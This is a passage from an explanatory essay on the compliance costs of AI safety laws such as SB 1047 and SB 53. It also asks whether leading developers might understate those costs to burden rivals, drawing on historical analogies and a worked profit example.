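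Rules on AI in use meet more of the conditions that push compliance costs down, and more of those that push them up. Thousands of firms will do similar compliance work, which should give software companies and consultants a reason to make it cheaper. But the same firms face vague duties and large fines, so many will buy more advice than they need in the first years. The history of Section 404 suggests that costs will start high and then fall, with the heaviest burden on small firms.

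SB 1047 had more of the conditions for cost overruns than the state laws that followed it. It combined a broad duty of care with a yearly audit, and a state agency would have written the binding rules for auditors only after the bill passed. Opponents were therefore more justified in fearing unpredictable costs from SB 1047 than from SB 53. However, Brookings points out that existing liability law requires developers to take reasonable care, so part of the cost of that duty should not be counted as a cost of the bill.

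### Why a company might understate the cost

The "cry wolf" argument assumes that companies want a rule to look expensive, but a company that expects to gain from a rule wants it to look cheap. DuPont had this motive because it held patents on substitutes for CFCs. In 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had destroyed trust in their products, large American meatpackers backed federal inspection, provided that taxpayers paid for it. Smaller competitors then faced barriers that the large firms could afford to overcome. Public Citizen lists the competitive interest companies sometimes have in a mandatory standard among the things that agencies overlook.

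Suppose a rule requires each developer to do $25 million of testing a year, and the leading developer already does 80% of it. The rule costs the leader an extra $5 million and costs a rival that does no testing the full $25 million. If the burden slows the rival enough for the leader to win $30 million of its sales, the leader earns $6 million at a 20% profit margin, which is more than the rule costs it. The leader can truthfully call the rule cheap based on its own costs.

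Fortune (2024) reported that critics of SB 1047 said the bill could concentrate power over AI in a few rich companies and stifle start-ups and open-source developers. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener later said that SB 53 turns developers' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". This raises costs mainly for rivals that had been doing less.

The largest developers' behaviour in 2024 does not fit the accusation well. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic cautiously supported it, according to Axios. Wiener said that the big technology companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly", as Transformer's *Wiener* reports. OpenAI did support Illinois's law two years later, when it had more to protect from new competitors, but that law also carried less liability risk than SB 1047.

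Anthropic replies that legal duties stop any developer from quietly dropping its safety practices, and that start-ups fall below the thresholds it proposes. It also asked for the change to SB 1047 that let California's attorney general sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. That lowered the legal risk for every covered developer, including Anthropic and its rivals.

The company's proposals are better evidence, because they show which rivals its rules would cover. Its 2026 framework set the revenue threshold five times as high as its first framework did, which would exempt more small competitors. A company that wanted to burden them would have had little reason to make that change. However, both versions cover a well-funded newcomer with little revenue, the kind of rival a leading developer has most reason to fear.
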